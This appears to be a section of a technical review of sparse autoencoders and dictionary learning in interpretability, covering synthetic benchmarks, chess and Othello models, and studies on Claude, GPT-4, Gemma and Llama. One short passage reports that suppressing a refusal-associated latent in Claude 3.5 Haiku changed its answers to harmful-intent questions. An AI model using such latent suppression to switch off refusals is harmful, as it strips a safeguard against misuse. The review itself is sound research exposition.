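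## Dictionary learning tested where the true features are known

Researchers can check dictionary learning against a known answer by inventing feature directions, adding up a few at a time to make artificial activations, and training a sparse autoencoder on those activations. They then look for a latent that points in nearly the same direction as each true feature. They measure the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

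### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Each feature was active on 0.625% of inputs, independently of the others, so about 20 were active at a time. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, which matched the truth. The researchers tested four types:

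- TopK keeps the 20 largest latents on every input.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a batch of inputs, so 20 is only the average.
- JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.
- Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, in which the first few latents must also reconstruct the activation by themselves.

TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

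A rough calculation shows how a dictionary of wrong directions can reconstruct activations so well. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest one to any given activation has a cosine similarity of about 0.34. Subtracting the activation's component along that direction removes about 12% of its squared length. Twenty such steps remove most of it, even if none of the directions is a true feature.

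Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded because its strict limit on active features leaves less room for alternative solutions. This can't be the whole explanation, because the true number of active features varies between inputs, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so a fixed limit of 20 is wrong on most inputs.

TopK did much worse in a second test, where the features had unequal frequencies. The most common features were active on about 1 input in 16 and the rarest on 1 in 316,000, while the average number active per input stayed at about 20. Each of the four types explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

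Those percentages count every feature equally. If the recovered features were exactly the most common ones, TopK's 43% would make up about 99% of all feature occurrences, and 8% of the features would make up about 55%. The autoencoders therefore recover a much larger share of the features in a typical input than of all the features. But the features they miss are rare, the kind that extra training data should add.

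### Absorption and too few active latents

Hierarchies among features cause a different kind of error. Suppose "dog" and "labrador" are perpendicular features of strength 1. On 40% of inputs only "dog" is active, on another 40% both are, and on the rest neither is. The autoencoder has two latents but may use only one at a time. With the correct dictionary, it misses one of the two features on every labrador, for an average squared error of 0.4. It can reduce the error to zero by pointing the second latent halfway between the two directions and using it for labradors. The "dog" latent is then inactive on labradors, which is the feature absorption described earlier.

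In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) prove that if the cap on active latents is below the true number of active features, and features occur together, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. Training therefore moves away from it.

One experiment used 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. There was no superposition, so the features could not interfere with one another. An autoencoder with 11 active latents recovered every feature exactly. With 18, some latents mixed several features, and with 5, all of them did. At 5 active latents, the trained autoencoder had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an autoencoder given the true directions, so a researcher choosing between them by reconstruction error would reject the one with the true directions.

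The mixing depends on which features occur together. In a smaller test with five features, each latent included part of any feature that tended to occur with its own feature, and a negative part of any feature that tended not to. There was no mixing when the features were uncorrelated. When the features' directions overlapped, the same pattern appeared with more noise, even though the cap was only 5% too low (1.9 instead of 2).

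Nobody knows the right number of active latents for a language model. In the artificial tests, the average overlap between latents was lowest near the true number, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured this overlap in autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The overlap rose sharply below roughly 200 active latents, and the latents detected known concepts best at about the same number. Many publicly available autoencoders use fewer than 100. This could complicate comparisons between models trained on different amounts of data. If the more heavily trained model has slightly more active features, a limit on active latents that was right for the other model will be too low for it, and its latents will look more mixed.

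The correct cap does not guarantee success, and theory does not always predict how training fails. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 autoencoders on artificial features, some of which were nested like "labrador" in "dog". Theory for two nested features predicts that the best solution merges them. None of the 200 autoencoders merged any features or recovered the full dictionary. They reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but used about ten times as many latents per input as there were active features. The typical feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with its best-matching latent.

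There is some evidence that larger dictionaries help with hierarchies. Peng and colleagues checked hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species in their text-embedding models. At every level of each hierarchy, latents matched the categories best in one of the two largest dictionaries, which had about 65,000 and 131,000 latents.

### A larger benchmark

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) combines these difficulties in a benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and siblings are never active together. Some features are active more often than others, their activations are correlated, and about 34 are active at a time. The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 latents because researchers expect dictionaries for language models to be too small as well. The small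 size makes mixing more likely, since a latent can reduce the error by covering parts of several correlated features, which researchers call feature hedging.

The researchers scored each latent as a detector for the feature it matched best. They used the F1 score, which combines how often the latent is right when it is active with how many of the feature's occurrences it detects. A perfect score is 1. Matryoshka autoencoders scored highest among the autoencoders, at about 0.88, although they reconstructed activations poorly. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples, scored 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. Most of the information was therefore easy to read from the activations despite there being 21 features per dimension, and the autoencoders' difficulty was in finding the right directions without labels.

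How the autoencoders are trained also matters. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types on the same benchmark, using the settings from their own experiments. With 20 active latents, the average best cosine similarity was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other three. Matryoshka came last, but it ranked first among the types tested by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who had improved its method for reviving inactive latents. The two teams measured recovery slightly differently, but that seems unlikely to explain the reversal. A poor result for one autoencoder is therefore weak evidence that the features are unrecoverable.

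### Varying the number of features per dimension

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the same benchmark for the most direct test of density. They varied the width from 1,536 down to 256 dimensions, which raised the density from about 11 to 64 features per dimension, and kept the number of features at 16,384 and the number of active latents at 25.

As the density rose, most types of autoencoder explained less of the variance. Matching pursuit, which selects latents one at a time, explained more, but its latents matched the true features less well. The earlier test on handwritten digits could not have revealed this, because nobody knew the true features.

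The earlier calculation suggests why. With 4,096 random directions, the best match removes about 5% of an activation's squared length in 256 dimensions but less than 1% in 1,536. A method that searches well for matches can therefore improve its reconstruction by using accidental overlaps, which are larger in a narrow layer. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this overfitting to superposition noise. It makes reconstruction especially misleading for comparing models with different densities.

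However, this experiment doesn't isolate density, because narrowing the layer also leaves fewer dimensions for each active feature. The earlier theory suggests that this second effect matters more. Sparse optimization needs a width of about 2k·ln(d/k) to read k active features out of d when their directions are known. For 34 active features out of 16,384, that is about 420 dimensions. The original benchmark has ample width, but the 256-dimensional version does not, so even a perfect dictionary might not be enough to read the features there.

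More training data would mainly add rare features to a network of fixed width, and none of these experiments adds features that way. The phase diagram in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* covers 1 to 8 features per dimension, but it shows how toy networks store features, not how well an autoencoder finds them.

### Chess and Othello

Board games make it possible to test dictionary learning on trained networks. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studied two small transformers with 512-dimensional layers, one trained on chess games and the other on Othello games. The training data contained only lists of moves, but the positions of the pieces can be read from the models' activations.

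The researchers used two scores, both based on F1. For coverage, they found the single latent that best detected each possible fact about a square, such as "there is a knight on f3", and averaged those latents' F1 scores. For board reconstruction, they predicted the whole board from all the latents that were right at least 95% of the time about some square.

| Score | Autoencoder on a network with random weights | Autoencoder on the trained network | Linear probe |
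|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The gap between the autoencoders' two scores suggests that the latents contain most of the information about the board but divide it differently from the researchers' list. For instance, when a latent for a common arrangement of pieces is active, it reliably indicates what is on several squares, but it is inactive in most other positions where those squares are occupied. It therefore helps reconstruct the board but adds little to coverage.

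This may not be the autoencoder's failure, because the network might not represent "there is a knight on f3" as a separate feature, even though probes can read it from the activations. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on which properties the researchers choose. They also used older types of autoencoder, although Shi and colleagues report that Matryoshka autoencoders, which reduce absorption in language models, did no better on board games.

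### Nearly random directions in a language model

Without known features, it is harder to tell whether an autoencoder has learned anything. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with versions they prevented from learning properly. In one version, the latents' directions stayed fixed at random values. In a second, called soft-frozen, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In a third, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, so training could not change what each latent responded to.

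The interpretability score measures how well one language model can predict which texts will activate a latent, using a description that another model wrote from examples. Guessing would score 0.5. The ordinary autoencoder scored 0.90 and the best restricted version 0.87 (0.88 in the detailed results). The restricted versions also scored close to the ordinary autoencoder on detecting concepts with a single latent (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts in the model's output (0.73 against 0.72).

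These figures use the best restricted version for each measure. The interpretability score comes from the soft-frozen version, which is less constrained than its name suggests. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature, so a latent can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with the feature. Its encoder can also learn exactly when the feature is present, which determines the interpretability score.

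The stricter versions did worse. With fully fixed directions, the autoencoder explained at most 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for the ordinary one. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability. The comparison shows that an autoencoder can score high on these measures with directions far from the model's features, but it doesn't show that ordinary autoencoders learn nothing.

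### What makes recovery fail

The table compares tests in which the true features are known. The chess count includes only the 768 facts about which piece is on which square, so the true number of features per dimension could be much higher.

| Test | Features and dimensions | Features per dimension | Active at once | Commonest feature compared with rarest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 50 features | 50 in 100 | 0.5 | 11 | 7 times as frequent | Exact with the right cap, mixed with the wrong one |
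| Karvonen and colleagues, chess | At least 768 in 512 | At least 1.5 | Up to 32 pieces | Set by the games | Coverage of 0.48 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, benchmark | 16,384 in 768 | 21 | 34 | 800 times | F1 of 0.88 at best |
| Korznikov and colleagues, equal frequencies | 3,200 in 100 | 32 | 20 | Equal | TopK 99.9%, others almost none |
| Korznikov and colleagues, unequal frequencies | 3,200 in 100 | 32 | 20 | 20,000 times | TopK 43%, others 7% to 9% |

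The number of features per dimension does not predict how well the features are recovered. TopK's near-perfect recovery came at the highest density in the table, while the wrong cap spoiled every latent at the lowest density. The last two rows have the same density and average number of active features, so the unequal frequencies explain TopK's fall from 99.9% to 43%. With equal frequencies, the choice of autoencoder made an even larger difference.

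A high density may still make these other problems worse. In the benchmark, for example, all types of autoencoder detected features less well when the features' strengths varied widely, because weak features are hard to distinguish from interference.

It is uncertain how well these results apply to language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched the length of their activations to those of Pythia-160M, and their benchmark reproduces several patterns seen in language models, including the advantage of probes over autoencoders. They estimate that each feature's largest overlap with another is similar to what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. But such a model would have over 400,000 features per dimension, compared with 21 in the benchmark. The largest overlap is a poor measure of density because it grows very slowly with the number of features.

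They also argue that a method that fails on such simple data is unlikely to work on a real model. This is less convincing for the test by Korznikov and colleagues, which may be harder than a language model in one respect, because its layer has too few dimensions for the number of active features. By the formula above, reading 20 active features out of 3,200 takes about 200 dimensions, twice as many as the layer has. In the earlier example, a language model with 50 active features out of a million needed about 990 of its 4,096 dimensions.

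In other respects the artificial data are too easy. Every activation is an exact sum of fixed directions, and inactive features have a strength of exactly zero. The data therefore leave out noise folding, the clearest way density itself can limit recovery.

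## Dictionary learning on large language models

Researchers have no list of a commercial language model's true features, so they judge a dictionary by indirect evidence, such as which concepts have a corresponding latent and how much of the activations the dictionary leaves unexplained.

### Which concepts get a latent

Anthropic first applied dictionary learning to a commercial model in 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the company's researchers fitted three sparse autoencoders to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activations. Many latents were easy to interpret. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images. When the researchers fixed this latent's activation at ten times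 its normal maximum, the model identified itself as the bridge. Another latent responded to errors in computer code but not to misspellings in English prose.

The dictionaries were far from complete. Sonnet could list every London borough, but even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. To find out why some concepts were missing, the researchers chose 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the autoencoders' training data. Concepts that were common in this text almost always had a latent, while rare ones seldom did.

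A concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents. Live latents were those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Latents | Dead latents | Live latents | A concept has an even chance of a latent if it occurs about once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | 1 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2.7 million tokens |
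| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 12 million tokens |

Making the dictionary 32 times larger therefore reached concepts only about 11 times rarer. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

This is much worse than one latent per feature would achieve under the earlier frequency law. With a = 1.2, a dictionary with one latent for each of the 12 million most common features would cover features as rare as one occurrence in 1.7 billion tokens. Sonnet may have many more features at each frequency than that example assumes. Some latents also represent variants of common concepts. The smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, and the largest had eleven.

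A dictionary can represent a concept that has no latent of its own by combining other latents. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. It is unclear whether the missing concepts were too rare for the autoencoder to learn or too rare for Sonnet itself, because both learned from similar text.

### How much data a dictionary needs

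For *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), researchers at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4. They also trained smaller ones until the error stopped improving. The number of tokens this took grew with the number of latents n as n^0.65 for GPT-4 and n^0.6 for GPT-2 small. At the GPT-4 rate, training an autoencoder with ten times as many latents takes only about 4.5 times as many tokens. They note that this trend can't continue indefinitely, because the number of tokens from which each latent learns would approach zero.

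Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, separated the amount of training from the variety of the data. They stored activations from Llama 3.1 8B and replayed them during training, varying how many different activations the store held while keeping the total number processed fixed. In their largest runs, which processed 1.28 billion activations including repeats, explained variance with 16,000 latents levelled off once the store held 20–40 million different activations. Each doubling of the number of latents doubled this requirement, which reached 160–320 million for 128,000 latents.

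That is roughly 1,200 to 2,400 different activations per latent. At the same rate, a dictionary of 34 million latents would need 41 billion to 82 billion activations. The linear growth agrees with an argument in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that data needs should rise in proportion to dictionary size if each latent's feature has to appear in the training data a fixed number of times. The growth is steeper than OpenAI's trend, perhaps because the two teams used different models and different criteria for sufficient training.

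Explained variance is a lenient criterion because common features dominate it. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) checked whether the latents themselves settle as quickly. They trained autoencoders on 5 million, 25 million and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. They paired each autoencoder's latents one to one with those of the reference, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A strict match required both pairings to select the same reference latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

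| Model and type of autoencoder | Strict matches at 5 million tokens | At 25 million | At 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3 8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

Reconstruction needed much less data. For the BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma, training on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as training on 500 million, with an average difference of 0.007 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even at 5 million tokens, the two pairings agreed on a counterpart for 67% of the latents, so the small dictionaries had begun to resemble the reference, although their directions were still far apart.

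Two details complicate these results. Ghosh and colleagues state that they fixed the batch size and the number of training steps and used each activation only once, which is hard to reconcile with varying the amount of data. If the smaller runs had fewer steps, some of the difference comes from less training rather than less varied data. Two of the three published example pairs also have the same index in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs started from the same random weights. That would make matches more likely.

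The rows aren't a fair comparison between models, since the dictionary for Qwen3 had 65,000 latents and the featured one for Gemma had 16,000. But they do show that researchers studying heavily trained models could easily stop training a dictionary before most of its latents had settled if they chose the amount of data by watching reconstruction. They could then mistake the unsettled latents for a sign of superposition.

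### Different runs, different latents

Two autoencoders can also disagree when both have plenty of data. Paulo and Belrose, whose matching method Ghosh and colleagues adopted, found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting weights learn substantially different latents. Shi and colleagues describe a more reassuring result by Leask and colleagues, who found that 94% of the latents in one dictionary had a close match in another. But those dictionaries had only 3,072 latents each, and several latents could match the same one.

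Work by Gerasimov and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues also review, offers a partial explanation. The latents that reappeared from run to run carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text, but together they occupied a subspace that also reappeared. The runs seem to have captured the same information but divided it into different directions, much as the same map can be described using differently rotated axes.

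Low agreement between runs therefore doesn't prove that a model has lost information to interference. But it does make individual latents less trustworthy, because a description of an unstable latent may apply only to the run that produced it.

### The part that dictionaries leave unexplained

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what public autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 leave out. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 latents active at a time, the unexplained share of the variance follows

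0.186 + 2.708·n^(−0.317),

where n is the dictionary size. This gives 31% for 16,384 latents, 22% for 1 million and 19% for 1 billion, although the last figure is an extrapolation far beyond the dictionaries they measured. If the formula held indefinitely, no dictionary would get below 18.6%.

They then tried to predict the error from the activation with a linear formula. If a dictionary lacks latents for some features, the error contains those features' directions, so a linear formula should predict part of it. Across the autoencoders, the formula explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error's coordinates, and a similar formula explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's size. Larger and smaller dictionaries mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly.

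The predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, as we would expect if new latents pick up missing features. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant when the number of active latents was fixed. Engels and colleagues also trained new autoencoders on each part. Those trained on the unpredictable part had worse reconstructions and less interpretable latents. Both parts harmed the model's predictions in proportion to their size.

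A slower, more thorough search for the active latents reduced the unpredictable part only slightly, which suggests that the single-pass encoder is not its main cause. Using the output of autoencoders from earlier parts of the model reduced the unpredictable part more.

### Why the constant is not a superposition limit

If every activation were an exact sum of a few features, a dictionary with the right directions and enough active latents could reproduce it exactly at any number of features per dimension. Error that never disappears therefore suggests that activations also contain something else, or that the training method falls short. OpenAI's researchers suspected a component with no sparse structure. Shi and colleagues report that the error fell only as n^(−0.04) on purely random data, compared with n^(−0.26) on GPT-2 activations. The error from a random component would therefore look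 almost constant as n grows.

The cap on active latents also affects explained variance. Koriagin and colleagues fitted a formula with the same kind of constant to their Llama results, and it implied that explained variance would never exceed 0.760, however large the dictionary. The autoencoders in that fit had 32 active latents on average. An autoencoder of a different type, with only 32,000 latents but about 100 active at a time, reached 0.763, so the apparent ceiling can't be a property of Llama alone.

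Shi and colleagues add that these experiments vary the dictionary size, not the number of features per dimension. To connect the constant with superposition, researchers would need to measure it in models that differ in density but are otherwise alike.

Koriagin and colleagues' tests on Qwen3 models are the closest comparison. They used autoencoders with 32,000 latents, 32 of them active, at comparable layers near the middle of each model. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 family on 36 trillion tokens, so the 1.7-billion-parameter model has about 21,000 tokens per parameter and the 8-billion-parameter model about 4,500. The autoencoder explained 79.6% of the variance in the smaller model and 74.3% in the larger one. The model with the higher ratio was therefore easier to reconstruct, contrary to what the claim would suggest.

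This is weak evidence against the claim, however. The smaller model's activations have half as many dimensions, so a dictionary of the same size has twice as many latents per dimension. The tests on artificial data also showed that better reconstruction can coincide with worse recovery, especially in narrow layers.

The unexplained share of variance is also a poor measure of how much of a model's behaviour a dictionary misses. Shi and colleagues cite an autoencoder that used 593 latents for a high-variance direction with almost no effect on the model's output, while an alternative trained to preserve the output used only two. They also describe a 2026 report by Gurnee and colleagues on proprietary models, which found a small component with a large effect. Gurnee and colleagues isolated the part of a concept's activation that most directly affects which words the model will produce. This part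 had only 6% to 7% of the variance, but when they swapped it for the same part of another concept, the model ranked that other concept among its five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest of the activation achieved this in only 5%.

### Curved features that absorb latents

Some features may be missing because other features take up too many latents. Michaud and colleagues modelled this for curved features, such as the circles that language models use for days of the week. An autoencoder can cover a circle with a few latents, or with many that each respond to a short arc, which reduces the error slightly further. If the circle is common enough, adding another latent to it may reduce the average error more than adding a first latent for a rare feature.

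To work out when this happens, let the feature of rank i have frequency proportional to i^(−a), as before, and let the error on a feature with n latents fall as n^(−β). If β is larger than a − 1, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size N. If β is smaller, the number grows only as N^((1+β)/a). With a = 1.5 and β = 0.1, for example, a dictionary ten times larger finds only 5.4 times as many features.

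A single curved feature can take up most of a dictionary's latents. In a simulation with a = 1.5, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature curved and gave every other feature a single direction. With 100 million latents, the simulated dictionary found only 3 million features and used nearly all its other latents for the curved one. This happened without superposition, because Michaud and colleagues assumed that different features lie in perpendicular subspaces.

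It is unknown whether real autoencoders behave like this. When Michaud and colleagues trained small autoencoders on artificial shapes, the autoencoders could use thousands of latents for some shapes. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as the strength of a real feature might, extra latents soon stopped helping. The estimates of a from language models are 1.08 and 1.24, so for the problem to occur, β would have to be below 0.08 or 0.24 respectively, which is a stricter limit than under the simulated value of 1.5. However, those estimates describe pieces of knowledge, and the frequencies of features may differ.

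In experiments on Llama 3.1 8B that Shi and colleagues review, dictionaries kept using more latents to represent a curved feature long after they had enough to span its dimensions. The experiments don't show how much of a whole dictionary goes to such features.

### Tracing how a model reaches an answer

Anthropic's circuit-tracing work of 2025 used dictionaries to explain individual answers. It relied on transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so their latents can replace the layer's computation. A cross-layer transcoder also predicts the outputs of later MLP layers. The researchers then drew a graph of how the active latents influence one another and the answer. They added error nodes for whatever the latents fail to reproduce, which keeps the graph faithful to the model but leaves that part of the computation unexplained.

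The replacement score is the share of influence from the input to the answer that travels along paths with no error node. Shi and colleagues report a score of 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents on an 18-layer model, and 0.37 for separate transcoders for each layer with the same total number of latents.

Most of this improvement seems to come from shorter paths. The completeness score, which measures single connections instead of whole paths, rose only from 0.78 to 0.80, while the average path shrank from 3.7 steps to 2.3. If each step avoids an error node with a probability equal to the completeness score, the chance that a whole path avoids them is 0.78^3.7, or 0.40, for the separate transcoders and 0.80^2.3, or 0.60, for the cross-layer one. These are close to the measured scores. Small errors at each layer therefore add up to a large gap in the explanation of a deep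 model.

When Anthropic's researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though this is their own judgement and they say it is hard to quantify. The graphs take the model's attention patterns as given, so they don't show why the model attended to one word and not another. Some of the failures therefore come from this omission rather than from a poor match between latents and features.

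### Are the latents useful?

Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionaries with imperfect latents are still useful for detecting a concept. The labelled examples were scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or unlike the test data, which are situations where dictionaries might have an advantage. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, classifiers that used latents did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression on the activations in all four situations. Adding the latent-based classifiers to a set of other classifiers did not consistently help.

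Wu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for steering, or changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations. They scored each method from 0 to 2 on whether the output contained the intended concept, followed the instructions and read fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, adding the average difference between activations with and without the concept scored 0.239, and steering with a latent scored 0.165.

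The earlier low score reflected the choice of latents as well as the dictionary. Wu and colleagues had relied on automatic descriptions to choose latents. In 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled examples instead, and steering with the latents they selected came close to the benchmark's fine-tuning reference, though it still did worse than prompting.

Dictionaries have done better when researchers needed to discover what a model was using. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize people's professions from data in which gender predicted the answer perfectly. They found the 67 latents in Pythia-70M that most affected the classifier, and a person switched off the 55 that seemed unrelated to profession. Accuracy on the group the classifier did worst on rose from 24% to 76%, while switching off the same number of random latents changed nothing. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy on the worst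 group rose from 18% to 50%.

A single latent can also have a large effect in a commercial model. In a preliminary update from November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but only 48% of them when the researchers added a harmful intent. Suppressing one latent associated with refusal raised accuracy to 93%. The researchers did not measure what else this changed.

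These results support using dictionaries to find unexpected concepts more than to detect or control known ones. The success of simple classifiers also matters for the claim about superposition, because it shows that many concepts remain easy to read from the activations when researchers have labels, as they did in the artificial benchmark. Researchers cannot run the same check on rare features that nobody has thought to label.

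### Decomposing the weights

Another approach divides up the model's weights instead of its activations. One reason to try it is that superposition also affects connections between features. The apparent connection from one latent to another includes contributions from every feature whose direction overlaps with theirs. In a one-layer language model, Olah and colleagues found that real connections and interference were similar in size for one feature, so a simple threshold could not separate them.

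Bushnaq and colleagues (2026), whose work Shi and colleagues review, split each weight matrix into components that each respond to one direction in the input and write along one direction in the output. The components must add up to the original weights, but only a few should matter on any one input. To enforce this, training searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant components whose removal changes the model's output most, and penalizes that change.

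Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with about 67 million parameters, of which they decomposed 28 million. The main run allowed up to 38,912 components. When they varied this limit from half to four times that number, the number of components in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. The transcoders they tested for comparison used more latents with larger dictionaries. They attribute the stable component count to the adversarial removal test, which should expose components that are only fragments of a mechanism.

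The decomposition doesn't fully pass its own test, because after 320 steps of searching, an adversary could still find combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal changed the output drastically. The model is also tiny by current standards. Each component is a piece of computation within one weight matrix, so the figure of 7,000 components is not a count of the model's features.

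Still, a count that does not change with the researcher's budget would help with the first half of the claim, since the crosscoder studies of Pythia provided no such count. If the count is also stable in larger models, applying the method to successive checkpoints could show whether the number of components levels off while the training data keep growing.
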